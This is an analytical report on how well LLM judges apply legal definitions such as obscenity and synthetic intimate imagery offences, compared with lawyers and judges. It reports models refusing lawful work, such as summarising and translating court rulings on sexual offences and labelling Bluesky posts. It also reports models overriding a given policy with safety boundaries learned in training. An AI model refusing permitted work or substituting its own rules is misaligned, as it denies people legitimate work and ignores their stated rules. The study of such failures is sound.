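The justices could also agree on an outcome while disagreeing about what counted as obscene. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Grove Press v. Gerstein* (1964), five justices voted to reverse a Florida judgment for three different sets of reasons, and the other four would not have heard the case. From 1967 until *Miller*, the Court reversed convictions whenever at least five justices, each applying his own test, found the material protected. It decided 31 cases this way. A dataset of those outcomes would record 31 clear verdicts, although the justices had no common definition.

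English law is concerned with harm to the audience. Under the *Obscene Publications Act 1959*, an article is obscene if its effect, taken as a whole, tends to "deprave and corrupt" people likely to read, see or hear it. The phrase goes back to an 1868 case in which, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, the author's intention did not matter. Ormerod and Laird (2021), in *Obscene communication and publication offences*, point out that an article can be obscene without being filthy or lewd.

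An English court therefore has to predict how a work would affect its likely readers, whereas an American jury has to judge how the average person in a community would regard it. The likely readers depend on how the work is distributed. The same magazine might be lawful if it circulates only among people it would not corrupt, and obscene if it is likely to reach others. An LLM judge that receives only the magazine's pages lacks information about who will read it.

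### Predicting other people's judgments

Suppose a bookseller in Mississippi asks a lawyer whether a magazine is obscene. The lawyer has to set aside any personal reaction and predict whether jurors would conclude that the average person in their community would find the magazine prurient and patently offensive.

A lawyer in Las Vegas and a lawyer elsewhere could give opposite answers about whether the same magazine is obscene, and both could be right, because each applies the standards of their own community. So could two lawyers in the same town thirty years apart, because the standards must be contemporary. These lawyers agree about the law, and the magazine need not be a borderline case in either place. A study that pooled their verdicts and calculated κ would wrongly count these differences as disagreement.

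A reference label for obscenity therefore needs to specify a place and a date. If a researcher asks a model whether a picture is obscene under American law without naming a community, the model has to assume one. Its answer may then differ from a lawyer's simply because the lawyer assumed a different community.

Two lawyers in the same place may still disagree about what local people think. A survey could help settle the disagreement. At the *Miller* trial, the state's expert on community standards was a police officer who had carried out an extensive statewide survey. The community in that trial was the whole of California. Attitudes presumably differ between the state's cities and its rural counties, so the answer can also depend on how large an area a court treats as the community.

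Even a perfect survey would leave some cases open because the standard is vague. The Court did not specify how many residents must find a work offensive. If 55% of them did, two lawyers who knew that figure could still disagree about what the "average person" thinks.

No published study appears to compare lawyers with language models on obscenity. A good study would give both groups the same works, name a community, and ask about each part of the *Miller* test separately. Researchers could check the answers on the first two parts against a survey of residents. The results would be less informative about AI-generated sexual images, which the obscenity exception to free speech does not comfortably cover, according to *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (Mei, 2026).

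### Recognising sexual content

The closest evidence concerns a simpler task, deciding whether content is sexual at all. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled tweets from a single day in 2022. Three people classified the text of each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. For about half of the tweets, they also noted whether the text contained adult content, meaning sexually explicit, pornographic or strongly suggestive material.

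| Samples | κ, adult content | κ, hateful, offensive or neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight languages | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Average of four countries (tweets in English) | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| United States | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| India | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Kenya | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Nigeria | 0.34 | 0.53 |

In each of the eight languages, annotators agreed more on adult content than on hate and offence. Results in the country samples were mixed, and in Kenya and Nigeria annotators agreed less on adult content. People may differ on what is "strongly suggestive", but κ also tends to fall when a category is rare, so the low figures do not prove that standards varied more there.

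People seem to recognise sexual content fairly consistently. This is only the first step in judging obscenity, because a sex education leaflet or a serious novel may contain sexual material without being obscene. The annotators did not have to judge whether a tweet would offend the average person in a community or whether it had serious value, and these are the parts of the *Miller* test on which people seem most likely to disagree.

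Written platform rules for sexual images also avoid those questions. In September 2026, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues) used 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky to test models that can read both text and images. The label "porn" was for explicit sexual content, and "sexual" was for suggestive content that stops short of explicit activity or full nudity. Bluesky allows consensual adult content if it is labelled properly, so these labels mostly sort posts rather than ban them.

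Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, received the full policy, including detailed rules that the researchers had derived mainly from the documentation of Bluesky's image classifier. On 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, they usually chose the same label (Gwet's coefficient was 0.78). When they differed on adult content, Qwen often chose "porn" where Gemma chose "sexual" or "figurative" (a label for suggestive drawings and cartoons). The models also tended to cite different rules for their choices.

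Two of the researchers then independently judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement. They agreed poorly with each other (κ = 0.27), which Majumdar and colleagues take as a sign that the judgments are highly subjective. But this figure covers all disagreements, including those about rudeness. Where Gemma had chosen "sexual" and Qwen "porn", the researchers preferred Gemma's decision in 89% of cases, so most of these disagreements look like mistakes by Qwen rather than cases that the policy leaves open. For drawings that Qwen had labelled "porn", they preferred Gemma's decision in only 62% of cases, so more of those cases may be doubtful. None of the people who supplied the reference labels was an expert moderator.

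"Sexual" was also one of the two least stable labels, along with "rude", when the researchers gave the same model a more detailed version of the policy. Some change is desirable, because a model's verdicts should reflect the added detail about the rule.

*GuardPaint* (2026), a study of safety in image generators, found a similar difference between clear and borderline images. It compared how well five models labelled images under a written policy on nudity and violence. All five handled gross violations easily. The main errors came from borderline images, where models misread the boundary of the policy in the same way each time. The study therefore rejected running a model repeatedly and taking the majority verdict, since the repeated mistakes would outnumber the occasional correct answers.

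Policies differ on where the boundary lies. *GuardPaint*'s rules explicitly treat underwear and athletic clothing as safe, while the detailed Bluesky rules count a woman in a sports bra with nothing over it as "sexual". A model that applied one policy's convention to the other task would be consistent but wrong about every such picture. A researcher could easily identify that mistake by checking the written rule, but under *Miller* they would first have to find out what the community thought.

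### When a model refuses to answer

Models sometimes refuse to process sexual material, even when the request is lawful. In the Bluesky test, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash refused up to 0.7% of the posts in one set, while the open models refused none.

Refusals can be much more common with severe material. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court lets its staff use small in-house models to draft translations and summaries, including of rulings on sexual offences. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, tested five open models on these two tasks. They chose 100 passages from the court's public criminal rulings for their severity, and most concerned sexual offences. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B refused 14.7% of summary requests and 7.0% of translation requests. Llama 3.3 refused 7.2% and 6.4% respectively, and Qwen3 refused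 none.

Some of the variation was unrelated to the content. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% of translations into German. The same request could also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute 27% of the variation in the models' behaviour to this randomness. Their refusal rates don't apply directly to classification, since a model may be more likely to give a one-word verdict on a passage than to translate it.

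In a test of an LLM judge, a refusal is a missing label. It is not a verdict that the material is obscene, as the Swiss examples show, because the models were refusing to translate published court rulings. The researcher has to decide what to do with the gap, and the choice can change the result a good deal. Suppose that a test contains 1,000 pictures, of which 50 are obscene. The model refuses to answer about 7 of those 50 and correctly flags 40 of the other 43. Its recall then depends on how the researcher treats the refusals:

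| Treatment of the 7 refusals | Recall |
|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 40 / 43 = 93% |
| Counted as "not obscene" | 40 / 50 = 80% |
| Counted as "obscene" | 47 / 50 = 94% |

The model refused to label only 0.7% of all the pictures, but 14% of the obscene ones. Refusals are likely to cluster this way because explicit material triggers them. Krippendorff's α allows for missing labels, but it does not correct for labels that are missing mainly from one kind of case. Researchers can recover some of the labels by repeating the request, and they should report the refusal rate separately for obscene and lawful material.

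## Synthetic sexual imagery: facts the image does not show

Publishing a realistic sexual picture of an adult may be a crime if the person is real and did not consent, but lawful if the person is invented. The two pictures can look the same. A lawyer or LLM judge relying on the images alone would then have to give both the same verdict and would be wrong about one.

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult online under certain conditions. In England and Wales, the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* covers sharing a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added an offence, in force since 6 February 2026, of creating such a picture artificially. The Act calls the result a "purported intimate image".

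The table compares the American offence of publishing a forgery with the English offence of creating one.

| Element | United States | England and Wales | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate content | An "intimate visual depiction", as an earlier federal law defines it | Appears to show the person in an intimate state | The image |
| Realism | A reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic picture | Appears to be, or to include, a photograph or film | The image |
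| Age | The person is 18 or over | The person appears to be 18 or over | US: inferred from the image or known from outside it. England: the image |
| Real, identifiable person | The picture displays a face, likeness or other distinguishing feature | The picture appears to be of another person | Outside the image, then a comparison with it |
| Consent | The person did not consent to publication | The person did not consent to creation, and the creator did not reasonably believe otherwise | Outside the image |

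### What the picture can settle

Intimate content and realism have borderline cases, but everyone who judges them has the same evidence. A cartoon, for example, fails both realism tests.

Under the American realism test, a forgery must by definition look authentic, so an ordinary viewer cannot tell whether the Act's offence for forgeries or its separate offence for authentic pictures applies. If the picture is authentic, the prosecution must show that the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person in it had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone took or obtained the picture. If it is a forgery, the prosecution must show that the person did not consent to publication. The English sharing offence avoids this problem by covering both kinds of picture.

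English law also judges age by appearance. A purported intimate image is treated as showing an adult if the predominant impression is of someone aged 18 or over, even if some physical characteristics suggest otherwise. The American Act relies on actual age, which a viewer can only estimate. The estimate matters because the offence for minors has different conditions. It requires an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire, and consent is irrelevant.

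Even under English law, the finished picture is sometimes not enough to decide whether the definition applies. Editing a photograph does not count as creating a purported intimate image if the edited version shows no person or intimate detail that the original did not show. A judge who has only the edited version cannot apply this rule.

### Who the picture shows

The laws on intimate images of adults protect real people, so a judge has to know whether the person exists and is recognisable. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They point out that existing guidance does not specify how close a likeness must be, which features count, or whether software has to assess identity the way a human investigator would.

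The TAKE IT DOWN Act partly answers the second question, since it mentions unique birthmarks as well as faces. It does not specify who must be able to recognise the person, and a sister might recognise someone a stranger would not. Mai and colleagues cite a study of one online forum in which non-celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. If that is typical, a model that recognises only famous faces would miss more than half of the victims.

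Software that measures facial similarity does not solve the problem. Mai and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Shahreza and Marcel of six face recognition systems that used synthetic faces. In every dataset, a similarity threshold matched some synthetic faces to real ones in the training data. When people checked the matches, some had no visible face, and the reviewers disagreed about others. A 2026 experiment by Kang and colleagues found that people's judgments of identity differ from computed similarity, though it used pictures made with older techniques.

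Some matches will also be coincidences. Suppose a program wrongly matches two different faces once in a million comparisons. A search for an invented face among ten million real ones would return ten matches on average, all of them wrong.

Identifiability therefore depends on a fact the image does not show, which is what the alleged victim looks like, and on a vague standard. Two lawyers given a photograph of the alleged victim may still disagree about whether the likeness is close enough.

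### Consent, purpose and harm

The American Act defines consent as a conscious and voluntary authorization, free from force, fraud or coercion. Agreeing to the creation of a picture or showing it to someone else does not establish consent to its publication. These rules clarify some of what counts as consent, but they do not help anyone find out what the person depicted agreed to.

The English creation offence also depends on whether the creator reasonably believed that the person depicted consented. A court considers all the circumstances, including any steps the creator took to check. Suppose two men create identical pictures of the same woman without her consent. One had seen a convincing but fake message in which she agreed, and the other never asked. Only the second may be guilty.

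Some conditions concern the publisher's purpose or the consequences of publication. One form of the English sharing offence requires that the person intend to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, and another requires that they act for sexual gratification. In the United States, publishing a forgery of an adult is a crime only if the publisher intends harm or the publication causes it. If the publisher did not intend harm, a moderator who sees the picture a minute after it appears cannot yet know whether the offence is complete.

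Lawyers may disagree even when they know all the facts. The American offence also requires that the person did not voluntarily expose "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting, and this wording fits authentic pictures better than forgeries. If someone publishes a forged picture of an actor who has appeared nude in a film, one lawyer could argue that the actor had already exposed what the picture depicts, and another that the depicted scene never happened.

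A model can also score well on consent without any evidence about it. If 900 of 1,000 reported pictures lack the subject's consent, a model that always answers "no consent" has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1. If only 100 lack consent, the same model's precision is 0.10. Lawyers who all assume that consent is missing would also agree perfectly without any evidence about it.

### How platforms decide without the facts

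The removal procedure in the American Act lets platforms act on a statement without investigating. The person shown, or a representative, sends a signed request that identifies the picture and states a good-faith belief that it is not consensual. The platform must remove the picture within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Act also protects platforms that remove apparently unlawful pictures in good faith, even if the pictures turn out to be lawful. A platform therefore has little reason to investigate consent, and its removals would make poor reference labels for the criminal offence.

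Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, platforms must instead treat content as illegal if the information reasonably available gives them reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including the sharer's state of mind, and no such grounds to infer a successful defence. Two platforms could properly reach different verdicts on the same picture if only one of them has a complaint from the victim.

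According to Mai and colleagues, guidance from Ofcom, the British regulator, on applying the legal definitions treats data that can be converted into a photograph or film as equivalent to one. This is easy to apply to a compressed file, but less clear for an image-generating model, which may retain traces of its training images. In one experiment on ordinary training images, researchers recovered only 109 near copies from 350,000 of the most duplicated ones. Whether such a model is "data that can be converted" into an image is an example of open texture.

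### Real and invented people in American law

In American law, the distinction between real and invented people matters most for images of children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court considered a federal ban that covered images made without any real child. As Mai and colleagues summarise the ruling, the First Amendment protects fully synthetic images unless they are obscene or show an identifiable real child.

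The Court had previously let states ban sexual images of real children, even if they were not obscene, because producing them harms a child. It reasoned that wholly invented images have no such victim. The government argued that experts might be unable to tell real images from computer-generated ones, which would make it harder to convict people who had exploited real children. The majority replied that the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. The Court thus accepted a legal distinction that might be very hard to make from the image alone.

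Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which covers synthetic images that are obscene under the *Miller* test. If the child is invented, the verdict may therefore depend on community standards. Mai and colleagues' overview of federal law also lists images indistinguishable from those of a real child. That category is hard to reconcile with their summary of *Ashcroft*.

In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent "pseudo-photographs", which include photorealistic AI-generated images. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers "prohibited images", which can be unrealistic and must meet a different content threshold. Neither offence requires a real child, and consent is irrelevant to both, so a judge can decide more from the image alone than under American law.

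In the United States, the constitutional position on images of adults is still open to argument. Mei argues that non-consensual synthetic images of real people are still largely protected speech under existing doctrine. If courts agreed, they could strike down parts of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and researchers would then have to relabel images they had correctly labelled as unlawful.

### How far professionals agree

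No published study appears to compare lawyers with language models on synthetic intimate imagery. The closest evidence on human agreement comes from two British studies of people who classified suspected child abuse images from closed police cases. Neither study tested a model, and the raters were not lawyers.

In *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues, 2017), an experienced researcher and four police employees independently decided whether images were unlawful. The police employees did not do this work in their current jobs. Each pair of raters had both judged between 1,212 and 2,233 of the same images.

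In *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material* (Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis, 2021), five forensic analysts who did such work daily sorted 99 files into the three severity categories that English courts use in sentencing.

The table gives the results. The chance figures, and the raw agreement for 2021, follow from the published data.

| | 2017 study | 2021 study |
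|---|---|---|
| Question | Unlawful or not | Which category of severity |
| Average agreement between pairs | 93% | About 94% |
| Agreement expected by chance | About 83% | About 34% |
| κ | 0.39 to 0.73 | 0.91 |

Judging by κ, the analysts seem far more consistent, but raw agreement was almost the same. Most of the difference in κ comes from the mix of material. Only about a tenth of the images in the first study counted as unlawful, while in the second each category contained about a third of the files.

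The 2021 study also did not test the line between lawful and unlawful, since all five analysts placed every file in an unlawful category. The 2017 study did test it, and when at least one member of a pair considered an image unlawful, both did in only 30% to 60% of cases, depending on the pair.

One κ in the 2017 study's table, 0.56, is probably a misprint. According to the text, four of the ten pairs reached 0.61, the threshold for acceptable agreement, but the table lists only three. The agreement percentages beside the 0.56 imply a κ of about 0.68, which would bring the table's count to four.

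The analysts agreed less about age than about severity. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement on exact ages was 0.63, or 0.73 when the calculation ignored any analyst's tendency to guess consistently higher or lower than the others. The highest and lowest estimates for a file typically differed by four to five years. No estimate exceeded 16, so these figures provide little evidence about judgments at the legal boundary of 18. The 2021 study by Kloess and colleagues cites research on that boundary by Cattaneo and colleagues (2009), in which medical experts and laypeople both did poorly at telling whether adults in lawful pictures were over 18.

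An invented person has no true age, so two people who disagree about the age of someone in a synthetic image disagree only about how old that person looks. A researcher has no birth certificate or other record to check to settle the disagreement.

### Why the comparison is hard to run

The law is one reason for the lack of evidence. Possessing or distributing child abuse images is generally a crime, so most researchers cannot assemble a test set, and sending the images to a company's model could be another offence. Kloess and colleagues worked with police forces and had security clearance. Mai and colleagues report that the United States has no testing exemption for child abuse material or non-consensual images of adults.

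Researchers therefore use lawful substitutes, and it is unclear how well the results apply to the real material. For intimate images of adults, one substitute is pictures of consenting volunteers. These may be adequate for testing whether a model recognises intimate content, but they cannot show whether it detects a lack of consent.

Recent English legislation restricts image generators as well as images. Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence to make or supply a program for generating purported intimate images. The test is what a reasonable person would think in all the circumstances. Another provision of the Act, not yet in force, makes it an offence even to possess a program made or adapted for creating child abuse images. There are defences for preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, but none specifically for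 academic research.

The same Act provides for a "technology testing defence". According to a government memorandum published by the UK Parliament, developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail without such a defence, and regulations may create defences for authorised testers. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) says the tests would cover extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material. The defence was not yet operational as of November 2026, according to Mai and colleagues.

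The defence is mainly meant for finding out what models can generate. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* gives the example of testing a model's capabilities to prevent future crime. The regulations determine whether the defence would also cover comparing an LLM judge with prosecutors on the same images. A police force that already classifies such material might be better placed to run the comparison, using a model installed on its own secure computers.

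Researchers could do much of the comparison with written case files instead of images. They could give lawyers and models files stating that a picture is a realistic, intimate depiction of an identifiable adult, and vary the evidence about consent, purpose and harm. Some files could omit a decisive fact to test whether lawyers and models notice that it is missing or guess. Researchers would still need pictures to test judgments of likeness, realism and apparent age.

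## How steady models' verdicts are, and how they compare with judges'

Most of the studies above compare a model's verdicts with reference labels. A good score does not show that the model would reach the same verdicts if someone ran it again or worded the rule slightly differently. The most thorough test of this consistency used safety policies for AI agents, not statutes, so it shows how models react when a written rule changes but not how they would handle section 130 or the *Miller* test.

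### Rerunning, rewording and changing the rule

Weng and colleagues gave LLM judges records of what AI agents had done and asked whether the conduct was safe or unsafe under a policy. The policy listed six kinds of unsafe conduct, such as sharing a user's data without authorization. They tested each judge in three ways:

- *Run the same prompt again.* Any change of verdict between reruns is noise, because nothing in the prompt has changed.
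- *Reword the policy without changing its meaning.* One version changed the sentence structure, another used synonyms, and another moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewording kept the same scope, exceptions and threshold, among other things.
- *Change the strictness on purpose.* The strict policy told the judge to choose "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient one covered the same kinds of conduct but told the judge to lean toward "safe" in borderline cases.

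A steady judge should keep its verdicts when the policy is reworded and give more "safe" verdicts under the lenient policy. The second test is necessary because a judge that ignored the policy would also keep its verdicts after a rewording.

A change of verdict is called a flip. To find out how many flips the rewording caused, Weng and colleagues subtract those that happen anyway:

excess flips = flip rate after rewording − flip rate on reruns

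GPT-5.4 mini changed about 7.9% of its verdicts when the prompt was reworded without changing its meaning, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 4.3%. But GPT-5.4 mini also changed 6.8% when it got the identical prompt again, compared with 0.7% for Haiku. The rewording therefore accounts for 1.1 percentage points of GPT-5.4 mini's rate and 3.6 of Haiku's.

| Model | Flips on reruns | Excess flips, equivalent rewording | Flips, strict to lenient | Share of flips classed as unreasonable |
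|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% | 31% |

The first four are small, cheap models of the kind that developers use for routine checks, while GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's flagship at the time of the test. The excess flips in the table are averages over the three kinds of equivalent rewording. Weng and colleagues emphasise a larger effect, from moving the exceptions to the front, which changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond its rerun rate and 9.5% when they repeated the test later. Gemini had a higher figure, 10.4% after changes in sentence structure, but it fell to 2.1% in the repeat, so the DeepSeek effect looks more reliable.

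Switching from the strict to the lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and all but one of the changed verdicts went from "unsafe" to "safe". For every model, this switch changed at least three times as many verdicts as any equivalent rewording did. The judges clearly used the content of the policy, and these figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the small judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. Still, moving an exception can change 9% of verdicts, which can decide whether an agent passes a safety test.

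Some of the rewordings may also have changed the meaning slightly. In one example from Weng and colleagues, a rule against sharing "private information without verified authorization" is reworded with synonyms to forbid disclosing "confidential data without confirmed consent". A lawyer would not treat these as interchangeable, because an employer may authorize a disclosure that the employee never consented to. A model that changed its verdict after this rewording might have been responding to the difference in meaning.

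### Flips on clear cases

Changing a verdict is more excusable in a borderline case, so Weng and colleagues used a dataset with two human labels for each case, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. They treated a case as clear if the labels matched, and counted a flip as unreasonable if it followed an equivalent rewording of a clear case. Among the four small models, 18% to 43% of flips were unreasonable, or 15% to 34% without the moved exceptions.

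One of these cases involved an agent that had republished copyrighted health information on a blog. Both human labels were "safe", and DeepSeek agreed on all three reruns and when the policy's sentence structure changed. When the policy used synonyms or put the exceptions first, DeepSeek answered "unsafe" because the agent had not checked whether it had permission. These verdicts are inconsistent, but a copyright lawyer might not consider the case clear, because the original page required permission for commercial use.

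The percentages are shares of flips, not of verdicts. GPT-5.6 Sol had no excess flips after equivalent rewordings, yet 31% of its flips were unreasonable. The calculation covers five kinds of rewording, three of which were meant to be equivalent, and half the cases in the main sample were clear. If GPT-5.6 Sol's sample had the same split, flips scattered at random would be unreasonable 3/5 × 1/2 = 30% of the time. The 31% is therefore no evidence that wording swayed the model. It suggests that its occasional changes of verdict were about as common in clear cases as in doubtful ones, which is still a fault. Measured against the same 30%, GPT-5.4 mini's flips were concentrated where they are most excusable, while DeepSeek's were not.

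GPT-5.6 Sol's negative figure for excess flips may be due to chance, but subtracting the rerun rate may also remove too much. Weng and colleagues apparently compare each reworded verdict with the majority of three reruns, but measure the rerun rate between single runs. Suppose a model departs from its usual verdict one time in ten, whatever the wording. A new verdict will differ from the majority of three about 12% of the time, while two single runs will differ 18% of the time. The formula then gives −6 points, although the true effect is zero. This could have hidden a small wording effect in GPT-5.6 Sol.

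Steadiness also depends on the policy. Under a second policy with a different structure, GPT-5.4 mini went from the least sensitive of the small models to the most sensitive, with 6.1% excess flips, while Haiku's figure dropped to 0.5%. A model that passes with one policy may fail with another, so these results cannot replace a test on an actual statute's text.

### When the rule conflicts with what the model has learned

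The lenient policy in that experiment fitted an ordinary idea of safety and only moved the threshold. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested policies that contradict that idea. They asked 13 models to classify requests that people might send to a chatbot. One policy classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a request for resources on self-harm.

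To follow the new policies, the models should have changed over 15% of their verdicts on a set of prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, but on average they changed about 5%. Their verdicts also matched the original policy just as well when the prompt left it out. So a high score under that policy is no evidence that a model used it, since the model's training would have led to much the same verdicts.

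Alloula and colleagues then removed the idea of safety from the task by giving the models the same rules but asking them to sort the requests into classes "1" and "2". The models followed the new policies more than twice as well, though still not perfectly. This suggests that they could mostly apply the rules, and that the words "safe" and "unsafe" led them to use a boundary learned in training.

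A deliberately absurd policy, under which only ball sports were unsafe, gave a similar result. Most models applied it almost without error, but Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya wrongly labeled as unsafe between 15% and 45% of the requests that were dangerous in the ordinary sense but unrelated to sport. Developers may want a safety filter to keep flagging such requests, but doing so is a defect in a judge that is supposed to apply someone else's rule.

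The models in the two studies reacted so differently probably because the policies differed in what they required. Weng's lenient policy encouraged the model to resolve doubtful cases leniently, and the sample contained many of them. Alloula's policies required the model to reverse its verdict on whole topics. Speech law often requires the same, because much offensive speech is lawful. A model that applies German law has to find the bare slogan "Foreigners out!" lawful, however hostile it is. Learned boundaries may also explain why Command R+ flagged hateful posts under a trespass provision, and perhaps some of its contradictory answers about free speech and punishability.

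### The same case before judges and models

Human judges do not always follow the applicable rule either. In an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, 31 U.S. federal judges decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The researchers varied whether precedent supported the lower court's decision, which should matter in law, and how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which should not. About eight judges decided each of the four resulting versions of the case.

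Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and sympathy did not. The opposite was true of the human judges, while law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much like the model. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked. A later version of the paper, *Judge AI* (2026), describes the model's approach as formalism and the judges' as realism, meaning that the judges were ready to depart from the law when they thought it led to a wrong result.

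Their next study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), reports that other leading models also followed the law in the war crimes case. It then turns to a second experiment with federal judges, by Daniel Klerman and Spamann, on which state's law governs a dispute. Some judges had to apply a traditional rule, which selects the law of the state where the injury occurred, and others a modern standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. If two Ohio residents collide in Michigan, the rule selects Michigan law, but a court applying the standard might choose Ohio law.

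GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases, about the rate expected from a coin toss. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) found no bias toward the more sympathetic party, so sympathy does not explain the judges' result. It did find some bias toward plaintiffs. Judges who were meant to apply the modern standard also tended to follow the old rule, and even judges under the seemingly clear rule were less predictable than the researchers had expected.

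GPT-5's 100% score is strong evidence that it can apply a stated rule despite irrelevant facts. It is weaker evidence about legal definitions in general, because the experiment repeats variations of one problem, and a model that solves the problem once is likely to solve it nearly every time. The correct answer is also clearer under the rule than under the standard. A judge who disagrees with the researchers about which relationship is most significant has not necessarily made a mistake. Some of the judges did make plain errors of fact or law, however, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

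*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) is a broader study, with six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models' decisions varied far less than the humans'. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored whether the result was just, and when told to do justice, they disregarded the legal rules. The human participants weighed law and justice against each other.

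This rigidity would help with an element such as whether a post names a protected group. It could hurt when the law requires weighing competing interests, as the German law of insult does. To follow that law, a model would have to balance honour against free expression, and none of these experiments shows how well models do that. Posner also sees the models' formalism as a possible weakness. He noted in the lecture that law students are similarly rigid and asked whether anyone would want them as judges.

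### Unstable answers to hard questions

Older models were much less steady on questions that had divided real judges. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 U.S. federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. They had a model summarise the facts and each side's best arguments, with the names changed. Then they asked each of three models 20 times which party should win, with randomness set to zero.

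Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 50.4%. The measure is strict, because a question counts as unstable if even one of 20 answers differs from the rest. A model with a 1% chance of departing from its usual answer on each run would be unstable on about 18% of questions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest technical causes, such as tiny rounding differences between the servers that run a model. All three models are now outdated, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rerun rate of 6.3% shows that newer models can still have the problem.

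A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found none of the analyses unsound. The model had weighed the arguments differently in each answer. One question depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech was no more extensive than necessary. The models found that it met this test when they upheld the restriction, and that it did not when they struck it down. Each answer was defensible, but the choice between them was partly random. A judge can be removed from office for deciding a matter at random, as one was by Virginia's highest court after tossing a coin to decide a child custody matter.

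The wording of a question can also change the answer. A federal judge, Kevin Newsom, asked language models about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether insurance covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of use by giving 15 models 138 insurance scenarios, each with the question worded in nine ways that should all lead to the same conclusion. One version asked whether the person was covered, "yes or no", another offered "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the person was, or was not, covered.

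Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same verdict in all nine forms of the question. That figure overstates the problem for a competent LLM judge, because most of the models were small, several had no training in following instructions, and some of the questions were confusing even for people, such as whether one disagrees with the statement that John is not covered. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine forms for 125 of the 138 scenarios, but in all nine forms for only five scenarios. Purushothama and colleagues point out that a party to a dispute could try different wordings until it got the answer it wanted from the model.

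### How a model can be steady and sensitive at once

These results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Posner and Saran varied the precedent or legal test that applied and how sympathetic the parties seemed. Purushothama and colleagues kept the insurance terms and the facts of each scenario the same and changed only the form of the question. A model can ignore sympathy for the parties but change its verdict when an exception is moved to the front of a policy, and a judge can do the opposite.

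A model's consistency also depends on how difficult the case is. Suppose a model scores each case from 0 to 100 for how well it fits a definition and returns "unlawful" above 50. If rewording the rule shifts the score by up to five points either way, a case with a score of 90 always gets the same verdict, but a case with a score of 52 can get either. A clear rule applied to simple facts puts most cases far from 50, which would explain GPT-5's perfect record. The questions that divided appeals judges probably lie much closer to the threshold.

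Closeness to the threshold does not explain every flip. Some of the flips in Weng's experiment happened on cases that people had found clear, so a case that is easy for people can still be close for a model. A model that mishandles the phrase "not covered" has misread the question, which can happen however far the case is from the threshold.

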